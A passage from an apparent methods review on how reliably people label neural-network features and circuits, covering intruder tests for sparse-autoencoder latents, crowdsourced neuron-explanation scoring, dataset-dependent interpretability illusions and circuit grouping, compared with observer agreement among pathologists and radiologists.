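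A simpler explanation is that both people answered the same questions. Easy questions would then raise both scores and hard ones would lower them, so the scores would move together even if they measured the latents poorly. Neither version of the paper states whether the questions were the same.

If both people answered the same questions, which is a normal way to measure inter-rater reliability, the 0.87 would show that they tended to succeed on the same ones. It would not show that a latent's score from four questions is stable, because another four questions could rank the latents differently. Researchers could separate agreement between raters from stability across questions by giving each rater two sets of questions per latent, one shared with the other rater and one not.

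The correlation could also have been 0.87 if one person had been consistently more accurate than the other, a gap that ICC(2,1) would reflect.

Paulo and Belrose also compared people with language models on latents for which a person had answered 10 to 20 questions and each model 100. The correlations with human scores were:

| Model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.83 |
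| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

By the same reasoning as before, sampling noise would limit these correlations to about 0.95 if *s* is 0.3 and a person answered 15 questions per latent. The four stronger models came fairly close to that limit. But people scored higher than Claude on most latents, so a model's scores could rank the latents nearly correctly and still understate how many of them people can recognize. In the sample of 40 latents, Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other, so how well a model appears to substitute for people can depend on which person a study recruits.

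### Marking the images that contain a concept

Intruder detection and the two-image task test whether people can recognize a feature's pattern. To test a written explanation of a feature, researchers can instead ask people where the concept it names is present and compare their answers with the feature's activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Top Activations* for 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five automated methods each explained every neuron, producing 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs.

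Crowdworkers saw 15 images with an explanation, such as "ground beetle", and selected the images that contained the concept. An explanation's score was the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation across 50,000 images. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations would get a low score, because the correlation covers the whole range of activations.

Having workers label all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for each pair. A random sample would be cheaper but would often miss the concept altogether. If 50 of the images contain it, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them.

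Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative items more often and then corrects for doing so. They first used SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to estimate which images contained the concept. They favored images for which both this estimate and the neuron's activation were far from average, and mixed in some images drawn at random. If an image was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw, they gave it one-fiftieth of the weight. This weighting keeps the sampling from making the final estimate systematically too high or too low.

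Overall, the method needed about a thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy, but the gain depended on how well SigLIP recognized the concept. In a simulation without rater error, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the average relative error from 180 images fell from 0.68 to 0.09 for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, but stayed at about 0.27 for concepts that it could barely recognize.

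In the main study, three workers judged each of 180 images per pair. This cost $2.16 per pair and $2,160 in total. An equally accurate study with random sampling and majority votes would have cost an estimated $90,000.

### Pooling the votes of unreliable raters

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how often workers make mistakes in a validation study using images that already had labels. Nine workers judged each of 600 images for each of ten neurons. The estimated error rate was about 23%.

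If the error rate η is the same for everyone and raters err independently, a researcher can combine their votes with Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes. After the votes,

odds that the concept is present = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [(1 − η)/η]^(yes votes − no votes).

At an error rate of 23%, each yes vote multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each no vote divides them by the same number. In one version of the analysis, every image started with a 5% probability. Three yes votes raise this to 66%, but two yes votes and one no vote raise it only to 15%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases.

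In another version, SigLIP supplied the starting probability for each image. If SigLIP gives an image a 50% chance of containing the concept, the same split vote leads to a final probability of 77% instead of 15%. This can reduce the number of human ratings needed, but it also gives SigLIP a large influence on images that raters disagree about.

The idea of estimating raters' errors and pooling their answers goes back to a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who were interested in errors in medical records. Their method works even when nobody knows the true answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

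The method estimates each rater's accuracy partly from their agreement with other raters, so it can rate people as accurate when they share the same error. If most raters label the "coff" feature "coffee", the one who notices "coffin" will look unreliable. Validation images with known labels avoid this problem as long as the labels are right.

Workers in the validation study also seem to have made shared mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.395 among them. If raters err independently on 23% of images, whether or not the concept is present, the expected kappa is at most 0.29, reached when half the images contain the concept. The workers probably agreed more than this because some images misled many of them at once, or because the workers were right and the labels wrong.

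Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a model in which some combinations of image and concept are harder to judge than others. The best-fitting version still had an average error of 23%, but it implies that three workers would all wrongly mark an image 5% of the time, compared with 1.2% under the simple model. Three yes votes would then raise a probability of 5% to only about 36%, instead of 66%. In practice, the simple model estimated correlations slightly better. They suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate an error rate for every image.

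Better raters would reduce the need for such corrections. Three of the authors judged 150 images for each of the ten validation neurons and reached a kappa of 0.774. Under the simple model, this implies an error rate of about 4% if a fifth of the images contained the concept and 6% if half did. However, the researchers had chosen concepts that seemed relatively unambiguous, and colleagues may interpret borderline cases alike.

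In the main study, kappa was only 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16. Careless work and poor explanations both contributed to this low agreement. For example, one method sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can match to images.

### Which explanations scored best

The average correlations for the five methods depend on how the researchers pooled the votes:

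| Method | ResNet-50, human votes | ViT-B-16, human votes | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

The columns for human votes use the 5% starting probability, though SigLIP still helped choose the images. Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activation. DnD and MAIA rely on language models and focus on the strongest activations, which can make their explanations too specific.

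Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than its lead over the other methods. The lead was statistically significant for both networks with the SigLIP starting probabilities (*p* = 0.002 and 0.004), but not with human votes alone (*p* = 0.06 and 0.43). Linear Explanations also used a SigLIP model to produce its explanations, so scoring with SigLIP estimates may favor it. A test that compared the methods neuron by neuron might detect a smaller difference, because it would remove the variation between easy and difficult neurons.

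The order of the methods is consistent only in first place, although Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as quite consistent. Averaged over the two networks, DnD comes third by human votes but last when SigLIP supplies the starting probabilities.

### Why rare concepts need more than agreement

Most concepts are absent from most images, which makes yes votes much less trustworthy than the error rate suggests. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images contain a mountain goat, and that raters are wrong 13% of the time whether or not there is a goat. Two raters will both say yes to about 76 of the 100 images with a goat and about 167 of the 9,900 without one, so they are right only 31% of the time when they agree on a yes. If a third rater must also say yes, about 66 images with a goat and 22 without remain, and the raters are right 75% of the time.

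The table extends the calculation to other base rates and to the 23% error rate of the crowdworkers:

| Images with the concept | Error rate | Raw agreement | Expected kappa | Concept present after two yes votes | Concept present after three yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 77% | 0.55 | 98% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 23% | 65% | 0.29 | 92% | 97% |
| 10% | 13% | 77% | 0.30 | 83% | 97% |
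| 10% | 23% | 65% | 0.13 | 55% | 81% |
| 1% | 13% | 77% | 0.05 | 31% | 75% |
| 1% | 23% | 65% | 0.02 | 10% | 27% |

Raw agreement is the same at every base rate, but kappa falls sharply because of the prevalence paradox. Someone who relied on the 77% agreement might trust yes votes that two raters agreed on, even though most of them are false.

Rater noise also lowers the scores of good explanations. Under the same model, if a neuron tracked a concept perfectly, its correlation with one rater's answers would be the square root of kappa. For a concept in 1% of images and a 23% error rate, that correlation would be 0.13. Pooling three votes with the 5% starting probability raises the correlation to about 0.35. The low correlations in the main study are therefore not enough to show that the explanations were poor.

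The calculation is probably too pessimistic for ordinary images, because few people would mark a photograph of a kitchen as containing a mountain goat. If raters missed 23% of the goats but wrongly marked only 1% of the other images, an image with two yes votes would be 98% likely to contain a goat, instead of 10%. False positives matter much more than misses when a concept is rare, so researchers should estimate the two rates separately, on images as varied as those in the main study.

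SAE latents can be even rarer. Suppose raters judged whether random tokens belonged to a category as rare as Arabic script (0.13% of tokens) and were wrong 13% of the time. A token that received three yes votes would then have only a 28% chance of belonging to the category. Arabic letters are easy to recognize, but a vaguer category such as sarcasm could well produce this many false positives.

### Correct answers without a shared explanation

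Two raters can agree on every answer while holding different ideas of what a feature means. For example, an intruder question about the "coff" feature might show four passages about coffee and one about tennis. A rater who thinks the feature responds to the drink and one who thinks it responds to the letters would both pick the tennis passage. They would also both pick an intruder about tea. Including a passage with "coffin" among the activating examples might reveal the difference, because the first rater could mistake it for the intruder.

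A rater might even identify the intruder without any idea of what the feature means. In the SAE task, the highlights in the intruder fell on random tokens. If the highlights fall on nouns in four passages and on "of" and "the" in the fifth, the rater can pick out the fifth from the highlighting alone. Researchers could reduce this clue by highlighting tokens of the same grammatical type in the intruder as in the other passages.

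Intruder detection works well for comparing SAEs because raters do not have to explain the features. But someone who builds a circuit from labeled features needs descriptions of them, and raters who can spot an intruder may not be able to describe the feature.

Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that the two abilities overlap only partly. Human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with one automated test of written explanations, in which a model judges whether highlighted tokens activate the latent, and at 0.48 with another, in which the model judges whether a passage contains any activating token. These tests also depend on how well a model writes and uses explanations, so the lower correlation does not necessarily mean that people lacked the right words.

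Oikarinen and colleagues' task uses words, but all workers receive the same label instead of writing their own. The task may also favor simple descriptions over more accurate ones that require expertise, because crowdworkers are not specialists. It does not test how a neuron affects the network's output.

Researchers could test recognition and explanation together by asking each rater to choose an intruder and then write down the pattern. They could then have other people use each description to make predictions about new passages, including some with close alternatives such as "coffin", and compare the descriptions by those predictions.

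## How people read dashboards and circuits

Raters see only a selection of a feature's activity on a dashboard. The dashboard's designer chose the dataset, the number of examples and the range of activation. If two raters agree after reading the same dashboard, they have interpreted that selection in the same way. A different selection might have led both of them to a different label.

None of the SAE feature studies described so far showed comparable groups of raters different dashboards for the same features, so most of the evidence about dashboard design is indirect. The intruder task comes closest to this comparison. People did better with passages from the highest deciles of activation than with passages from the full range, but the experiment measured their accuracy rather than how often they agreed with each other.

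### One neuron, four datasets

The clearest evidence that the choice of text matters comes from BERT, an older Google language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. In the top sentences from online novels, characters took objects out of pockets and briefcases.

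Someone who saw only one of these lists would probably form a clear and confident interpretation. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

They also had two annotators judge whether each set of ten sentences contained a pattern. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for strong activation or at random. Some sets came from random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons.

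| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Split | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 27 | 0 | 6 | −0.10 |
| Random draw | 4 | 14 | 11 | 0.14 |

The kappas can be calculated from the published counts by pooling the two annotators' answers, as Fleiss' kappa does. They are rough, with standard errors of about 0.2 for neurons and random draws and 0.4 for random directions. The negative value is another case of the prevalence paradox, because the annotators found a pattern in nearly every set from a random direction.

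The agreement about neurons looks fairly good, but it is only agreement that a pattern exists, not about what the pattern is. Two people could both say yes for neuron 221, one because of the songs and the other because of people taking things out of their pockets.

The annotators also found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together in its activation space, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of that space, so what the sentences have in common changes from one collection to the next. The pattern in the ten sentences is real, but it may have little to do with what the neuron represents.

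Some of the disagreement probably came from how readily each annotator sees patterns. The six annotators reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. That range overstates how much they differed in this tendency, because they did not all judge the same sets and one set could contain several patterns.

It is unclear how strong the illusion is for SAE latents. A BERT neuron gives every sentence a score, so every collection has ten top sentences even if the neuron's concept never occurs in it. A latent is zero on most inputs, so a collection without its concept may produce no examples, which is less misleading. But a dashboard can still mislead if the collection contains only one of the latent's meanings. For example, a dashboard built from restaurant reviews would probably show the "coff" feature firing on "coffee" but never on "coffins".

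A varied dataset helps only if the examples people see are also varied. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and took its examples for each neuron from at least two of those sources. The paper acknowledges that a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text. Sampling separately from each source would prevent this.

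### Why identical examples can produce agreement on a wrong label

Suppose that 10% of the inputs that activate a feature reflect a second meaning. A random sample of five activating examples misses that meaning 59% of the time, a sample of ten 35% of the time, and a sample of twenty 12% of the time.

If two raters read the same ten examples and none shows the second meaning, both will miss it, like the three people who saw only examples about coffee. If each rater gets a separate random sample of ten, there is a 45% chance that exactly one of them sees the second meaning. Their labels may then differ, which gives the researcher a reason to look again.

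Giving each rater a separate sample of examples will usually lower agreement, but the lower figure better predicts whether another team would reach the same label from its own data. I would use shared examples for some features and separate ones for others, because the gap between the two agreement figures shows how much the labels depend on which examples raters saw. Lengthening the list of top examples helps much less if a feature's second meaning appears only at weaker activations.

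Arithmetic is a rare case in which researchers could check their labels against everything a feature does within a task. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Besides using the usual dashboard, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on the ordinary examples. For instance, the researchers had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also fire on 2 + 3 and 7 + 8. Because adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives an answer ending in 5, a second person reading the same examples could easily have made the same mistake. Ameisen and colleagues expect mislabeling to be worse for a feature about refusing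 requests, for which nobody can draw a complete plot.

### Output effects, context and labels already on the page

A dashboard's list of output tokens is most informative for features in a model's later layers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that both the list and the top examples focus too narrowly on the token where a feature fires. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also influence words much later in the text, which a list of likely next tokens does not show.

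People may find output effects harder to describe than inputs. Arora and colleagues had an expert describe eight groups of neurons, then had language models predict the groups' behavior from the descriptions. The predictions correlated with the actual behavior at 0.78 for inputs but only 0.65 for outputs. With descriptions written by language models, the correlations were 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, so the outputs were not simply harder to predict. But the researchers kept the best of twenty attempts by the models at each description. Because the study used only one expert, we can't tell whether other people would have had the same difficulty.

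The prompt a rater is looking at can also suggest the wrong label. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes a feature that fires on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". From that prompt alone, it looks like a detector for the word "is". In related prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", and at all these positions the word "capital" is about to follow. Two raters who saw only the first prompt might well agree on the label "is", while a rater who also saw the others would write "say 'capital'".

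A machine-written label on the dashboard could affect agreement even more directly. If two raters start from the label "references to coffee", which Ronge and colleagues found to be wrong, they may both look for coffee and find it. Their agreement would then partly reflect the label's influence. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels, although they generally found human labels more reliable.

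The study by Kim and colleagues, in which one expert read a machine-written summary first, was too small to show how seeing a machine's label affects raters' judgments. A proper test would hide the label from a random half of the raters, then compare the two groups' agreement and their predictions on new examples. Medical researchers have run related experiments in which readers see an AI's suggestion. Until someone runs such a test for features, it seems safest to have raters write down their own interpretation before they see the machine's.

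### Deciding which features belong in a circuit

When people interpret a circuit, they also decide which features to keep, which to group together, and what to call each group, so two people could agree about every feature's dashboard and still draw different circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues start their circuits from an attribution graph, which maps what contributed to a model's output on a particular prompt. The graph's features come from a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that approximates part of the model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. The graph's connections show how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output. The full graph is far too large to read, so software removes the parts with little influence.

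Researchers have to choose how much of the graph the software removes. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while other settings left from 27 to 236. A person then picks the parts worth presenting. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those indicating that the prompt is a math problem. Another analyst might be interested in those features.

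*Sparse Feature Circuits* measured the effect of selecting features by human judgment. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found 67 features in the circuit behind its answers, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and removed those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

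These results are good evidence that the judgments were useful as a whole. However, the main text compares the judgments with a causal ranking, not with a second person's choices. When the researchers instead removed the 55 features that most affected the prediction of gender, the overall accuracies were nearly the same, at 88.5% and 54.3%. But accuracy for the worst-served group, such as male nurses, was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% using the human judgments. The two methods therefore probably removed somewhat different features, which the overall accuracies alone would not have shown.

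Adding a second judge would have been easy, but raw agreement would have overstated the judges' reliability. Two people who each discarded 55 of the 67 features at random would agree on about 71% of them. They would share only about two of their twelve retained features, so the overlap among retained features would be more informative.

### Grouping features and naming the groups

Ameisen and colleagues group related features into what they call supernodes. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. Someone studying how the model handles capital letters would have good reason to keep them separate.

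The researchers group features by the text that activates them, by their effects on the output or by their connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried automated clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed. One group about Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because its response to his name is what matters for the prompt.

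This flexibility is reasonable when the aim is to explain one prompt, but it gives a second analyst little guidance. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge whether the groups made sense. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier grouping was manual, so it is unclear what properties a good group should have. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes the usual workflow as grouping features by intuition and refining the groups by trial and error, which takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt.

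Researchers could measure agreement about groups by checking, for every pair of features, whether each analyst put the two together. Cohen's kappa for these decisions is known as the adjusted Rand index. Suppose a circuit has three features about Texas and three that promote the word "Austin". One analyst makes two groups of three, and another does the same but puts one of the Texas features in its own group. They agree about 13 of the 15 pairs, and kappa is 0.71.

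This calculation covers only features that both analysts kept, so the analysts would also have to report how well they agreed on which features to keep. Comparing group names raises the same difficulties as comparing labels for single features. The connections need names too, and these may be harder to agree on, judging by how often the two researchers in *From Input to Output* disagreed about how a single latent's inputs relate to its outputs.

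Small disagreements can add up over a whole circuit. If two analysts had a 90% chance of agreeing about each of six groups, independently of the others, they would agree about all six only 53% of the time. In practice the groups are not independent, because an analyst who knows that one group represents Dallas and another promotes "Austin" is likely to guess "Texas" for the group between them. That context could raise agreement whether or not the guess is right. Circuit analysis does not always need perfect labels, however, and Ameisen and colleagues report finding significant structure with imperfect ones.

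### Human groups compared with automated ones

Several recent studies compare human interpretations of circuits with automated ones, but the human interpretations come from a single expert or one existing set of annotations. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The human versions averaged 33.7 features in 6.6 groups. A language model given the 50 most influential features of each graph put, on average, 26.9 features into 7.1 groups. These sizes are similar, but the study does not report how many features the two versions shared or how often the annotators and the model grouped the same features together.

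Patel and colleagues instead scored how coherent the groups of features were. A language model had to pick the feature that belonged to a group from ten candidates. It was right 81% of the time for the automated groups and 67% for the human ones. This test probably favored the automated groups, because it used the same kind of feature descriptions that the model had sorted to make them. When the test used passages of text rather than descriptions, accuracy was about 82% for both.

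In the published examples, the model's groups and the human groups differ somewhat in how finely they divide the features. For a prompt about the season after spring, the model made a group called "say summer", while the human group covered seasons and times of year in general. For an analogy about countries and languages, the model separated countries, nationalities and languages, while the human groups were broader.

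A group of features can be coherent without showing how a circuit works. Patel and colleagues also applied their method to about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups were named for an arithmetic mechanism, and most were named for digits or symbols. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, a language model matched features to their groups 87% of the time. People might agree just as readily that a group called "plus sign" contains features for plus signs, without learning anything about how the model adds.

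Birardi and Paulo compared groupings by using them to change a model's answers. For the prompt about Dallas, a human annotation placed 21 features in five groups, while their rule-based method placed 458 in eight. Even if the 458 included all 21, the two versions would share less than 5% of the features used in either.

They then took prompts about cities in the 49 other states, suppressed the features for each original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 states with the human groups and for 40 with the automated ones. Random features never had this effect. The two versions support much the same conclusion, that the model uses these concepts to find the capital, although they disagree greatly about which features to include. Dallas was the only prompt with a human-labeled graph, so the human annotation supplied only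 the features to amplify, and the experiment compares two versions of one circuit.

Two analysts who group features differently could also both succeed in such an experiment. Ameisen and colleagues describe their interventions as very coarse, since they usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. To find out whose grouping is better, the analysts would need to pick a feature they had put in different groups, predict what changing it alone would do, and then try it.

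## Agreement among pathologists and radiologists

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and radiologists from X-rays and other scans. Both look at an image and decide which named pattern it contains, much as a person does when reading a feature's dashboard. They also have years of training and use categories that their professions have defined in writing. Medical researchers have often shown the same images to many of them, so these studies are an extensive record of how far trained people agree about visual patterns.

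### Breast biopsies

The Breast Pathology study (B-Path), whose main results appeared in 2015, tested 115 pathologists who read breast biopsies in their normal work in eight US states. The researchers divided 240 biopsies into four sets of 60, and each pathologist read one set, with a single slide per biopsy. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into four categories, from mildest to most serious: benign tissue; atypia, in which abnormal cells raise the risk of later cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts; and invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding tissue.

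Three leading breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses by reading every slide separately and then settling their differences in four full-day meetings. The 115 pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of their 6,900 diagnoses, but agreement varied widely by category. The last two columns of this table come from a follow-up in which 49 pathologists read the same 60 slides again at least nine months later.

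| Category | Pathologists matching the reference | Panel members' first readings matching the reference | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 91% | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% | 89% |

Agreement was high for invasive cancer and low for atypia, partly because pathologists can rate atypia too low or too high but can only rate invasive cancer too low. They rated 35% of atypia slides too low and 17% too high. However, DCIS can also be rated too low or too high, and they recognized it far more often. An editorial quoted by the laboratory magazine CLP suggests another reason. It describes breast pathology as "a biological continuum from normal to invasive cancer" that doctors have to divide into categories to choose a treatment. If many slides lie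 near a boundary, careful people will place them on different sides of it.

The overall figure of 75.3% probably understates agreement in ordinary practice, because atypia made up 30% of the test slides but only 4% to 10% of real biopsies. But the rarity of atypia also makes a diagnosis of it less trustworthy in practice. Pathologists rated 13% of the benign slides too high, and benign biopsies are so common that this error rate produces many false diagnoses of atypia. According to The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, the researchers estimated that the expert panel would downgrade half of all atypia diagnoses based on a single slide.

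### Reading the same image twice

In the follow-up to B-Path, two pathologists agreed about atypia 43% of the time, and one pathologist reading the same slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Differences between pathologists therefore accounted for only a small part of the disagreement. The pathologists probably had no settled view of many of these slides.

A study of breast ultrasound found the opposite pattern. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, Elverici, Zengin and colleagues (2013) had two radiologists, with 10 and 14 years of experience, classify 245 breast lesions twice, two months apart. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a vocabulary that the American College of Radiology introduced for mammograms in 1993 and extended to ultrasound in 2003. Each radiologist was fairly consistent across the two readings, with kappas of 0.64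 and 0.83, but they agreed much less with each other, with a kappa of 0.35.

The two patterns need different remedies. The radiologists could have compared their interpretations of the categories and agreed on one. Agreeing on an interpretation would help less with atypia, where a pathologist's own judgment changes from one reading to the next. Researchers cannot tell these situations apart in a feature study if they measure only agreement between raters.

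The time between readings also matters. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a program that taught 751 pathologists to judge whether the share of tumor cells with the protein PD-L1 exceeds a threshold. Participants scored the same 15 samples on two days. They repeated their first verdict 95.9% of the time for a threshold of 1% (a kappa of 0.87) and 91.4% of the time for a threshold of 50% (a kappa of 0.83). People may remember their first answers after such a short interval, so these figures could overstate how consistent they would be after nine months.

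### Prostate cancer grades

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the appearance of its glands. In the Gleason system, they grade each of the two main patterns in the tissue and add the grades to get a score from 2 to 10. In *Interobserver reproducibility of Gleason grading of prostatic carcinoma* (2001), ten specialists scored 46 biopsies, and each specialist's weighted kappa with the others was between 0.56 and 0.70. At least seven of the ten chose the same broad score group for 38 of the biopsies. The other eight biopsies included tumors on the border between two patterns.

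In a companion paper with the same title, Lane, Johnson and colleagues (2001) sent the 38 clearer cases to 41 general pathologists in Georgia. The pathologists' overall kappa was 0.435, with a range of 0.00 to 0.88. Agreement would probably have been even lower if the researchers had included the eight cases that divided the specialists.

The general pathologists' errors also tended toward low grades. They graded too low in 47% of their readings of tumors that the specialists had scored 5–6, and in 47% of their readings of tumors scored 7. Averaging many opinions removes random errors but not a shared bias like this one.

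### A boundary that became important

HER2 is a protein that some breast cancers produce in large amounts. Pathologists stain the tissue and score the amount of HER2 as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. For about two decades, treatment depended only on whether a tumor was HER2-positive, which meant a score of 3+, or 2+ with extra copies of the HER2 gene. Experts agree well on that distinction. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, a study of 405 tumors, three sets of readings had an average pairwise agreement of 96.6% and a kappa of 0.90.

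A trial then found that the drug trastuzumab deruxtecan also helped patients whose tumors had low levels of HER2. Doctors had classed these tumors as negative, so the difference between scores of 0 and 1+ had not affected treatment. After the trial, it could determine whether a patient was eligible for the drug.

Zaakouk, Quinn and colleagues (2023) measured agreement on the finer scale in *Concordance of HER2-low scoring in breast carcinoma among expert pathologists*. Sixteen experts from the United Kingdom and Ireland scored the same slides of 50 tumors, most of which were in the lower part of the scale. All 16 agreed on only three tumors, which they scored 3+. Individual pathologists scored between one and 20 tumors as 0, but the range for 3+ was narrower, from four to nine.

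Pairs of pathologists mostly had moderate to substantial agreement on the full sample, but fair to moderate agreement on the 36 HER2-low tumors alone. Kappa tends to be lower in a narrower sample anyway, so the gap probably exaggerates how much worse they were at judging low scores. The range from one to 20 does not have this problem, and it means a patient's eligibility could depend on who read the slide.

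The change in treatment made a previously harmless disagreement among pathologists matter, but it did not make them less reliable. The same could happen with feature labels. Two people might disagree about whether a feature represents base64 in general or only base64 that encodes ordinary text. Their disagreement would not matter if they used the feature to sort documents by format, but it would if they used it to detect hidden messages.

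*Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) shows how overall agreement can hide such a problem. A specialist reviewed 610 breast specimens that other doctors had sent for a second opinion. In 90% of specimens, the specialist agreed with the original report about whether atypical ductal hyperplasia, a form of atypia, was present. But the specialist confirmed only 31 of the 74 original diagnoses of it, and kappa was 0.44. For high-grade DCIS, which looks more clearly abnormal, kappa was 0.68. These specimens were probably harder to diagnose than average, since someone had wanted a second opinion on them.

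### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (1994), Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists read each film. They found that radiologists can differ, sometimes substantially, in what they see and what they recommend. They noted that some disagreement is likely among ten readers, so comparing radiologists two at a time gives a more conservative estimate of disagreement.

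The number of readers can greatly affect how often they all agree. If each reader independently departs from the usual answer on 5% of images, two readers will both give that answer for 90% of images, ten for 60% and sixteen for 44%. Unanimity among the 16 HER2 experts was therefore a much harder test than agreement between the two ultrasound radiologists, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

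Radiologists also judge how dense a breast is. Dense tissue appears white on a mammogram and can hide a tumor. By 2016, about half of US states required clinics to inform women about their breast density. *Variation in Mammographic Breast Density Assessments Among Radiologists in Clinical Practice* (Sprague et al., 2016) examined 216,783 mammograms that 83 radiologists had read in their ordinary work. The radiologists rated 36.9% of the mammograms as dense. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the share for individual radiologists ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%.

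The radiologists saw different women, so some of that range could reflect differences among their patients. But the variation persisted within nearly all groups of similar age and body mass index. Among 34,271 women whose consecutive mammograms went to different radiologists, 17.2% received one dense and one non-dense rating, though some women's breast density may have changed between the two mammograms.

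If the two ratings had been independent, with 36.9% of them dense, they would have differed for about 47% of women. The observed 17.2% therefore gives a fairly good kappa of roughly 1 − 17.2/46.6, or 0.63. This average can hide a few radiologists with extreme thresholds, and good agreement among the rest does little to help a woman who sees one of them. Feature studies with several raters should therefore report each rater's share of "interpretable" verdicts as well as kappa.

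Disagreement about an image often leads to disagreement about how to manage the patient. Berg, Campassi and Langenberg found that radiologists using BI-RADS agreed on how to manage only 47 of 86 lesions (55%). As with the ultrasound images, radiologists were more consistent with themselves than with one another, repeating their own recommendation in 47 of 55 cases (85%) when they reread lesions.

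### Unclear definitions and rare findings

The largest of these studies separates two possible reasons for low agreement, the rarity of a finding and the vagueness of its definition. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries as they talked through their interpretations of chest X-rays. The researchers converted what each person said into 14 standard findings and calculated Fleiss' kappa from 22,712 images with more than one reader. These are some of the results:

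| Finding | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) | 0.92 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 |
| Fracture | 0.70 |
| Lung lesion | 0.60 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 |
| "Pleural Other" | 0.23 |

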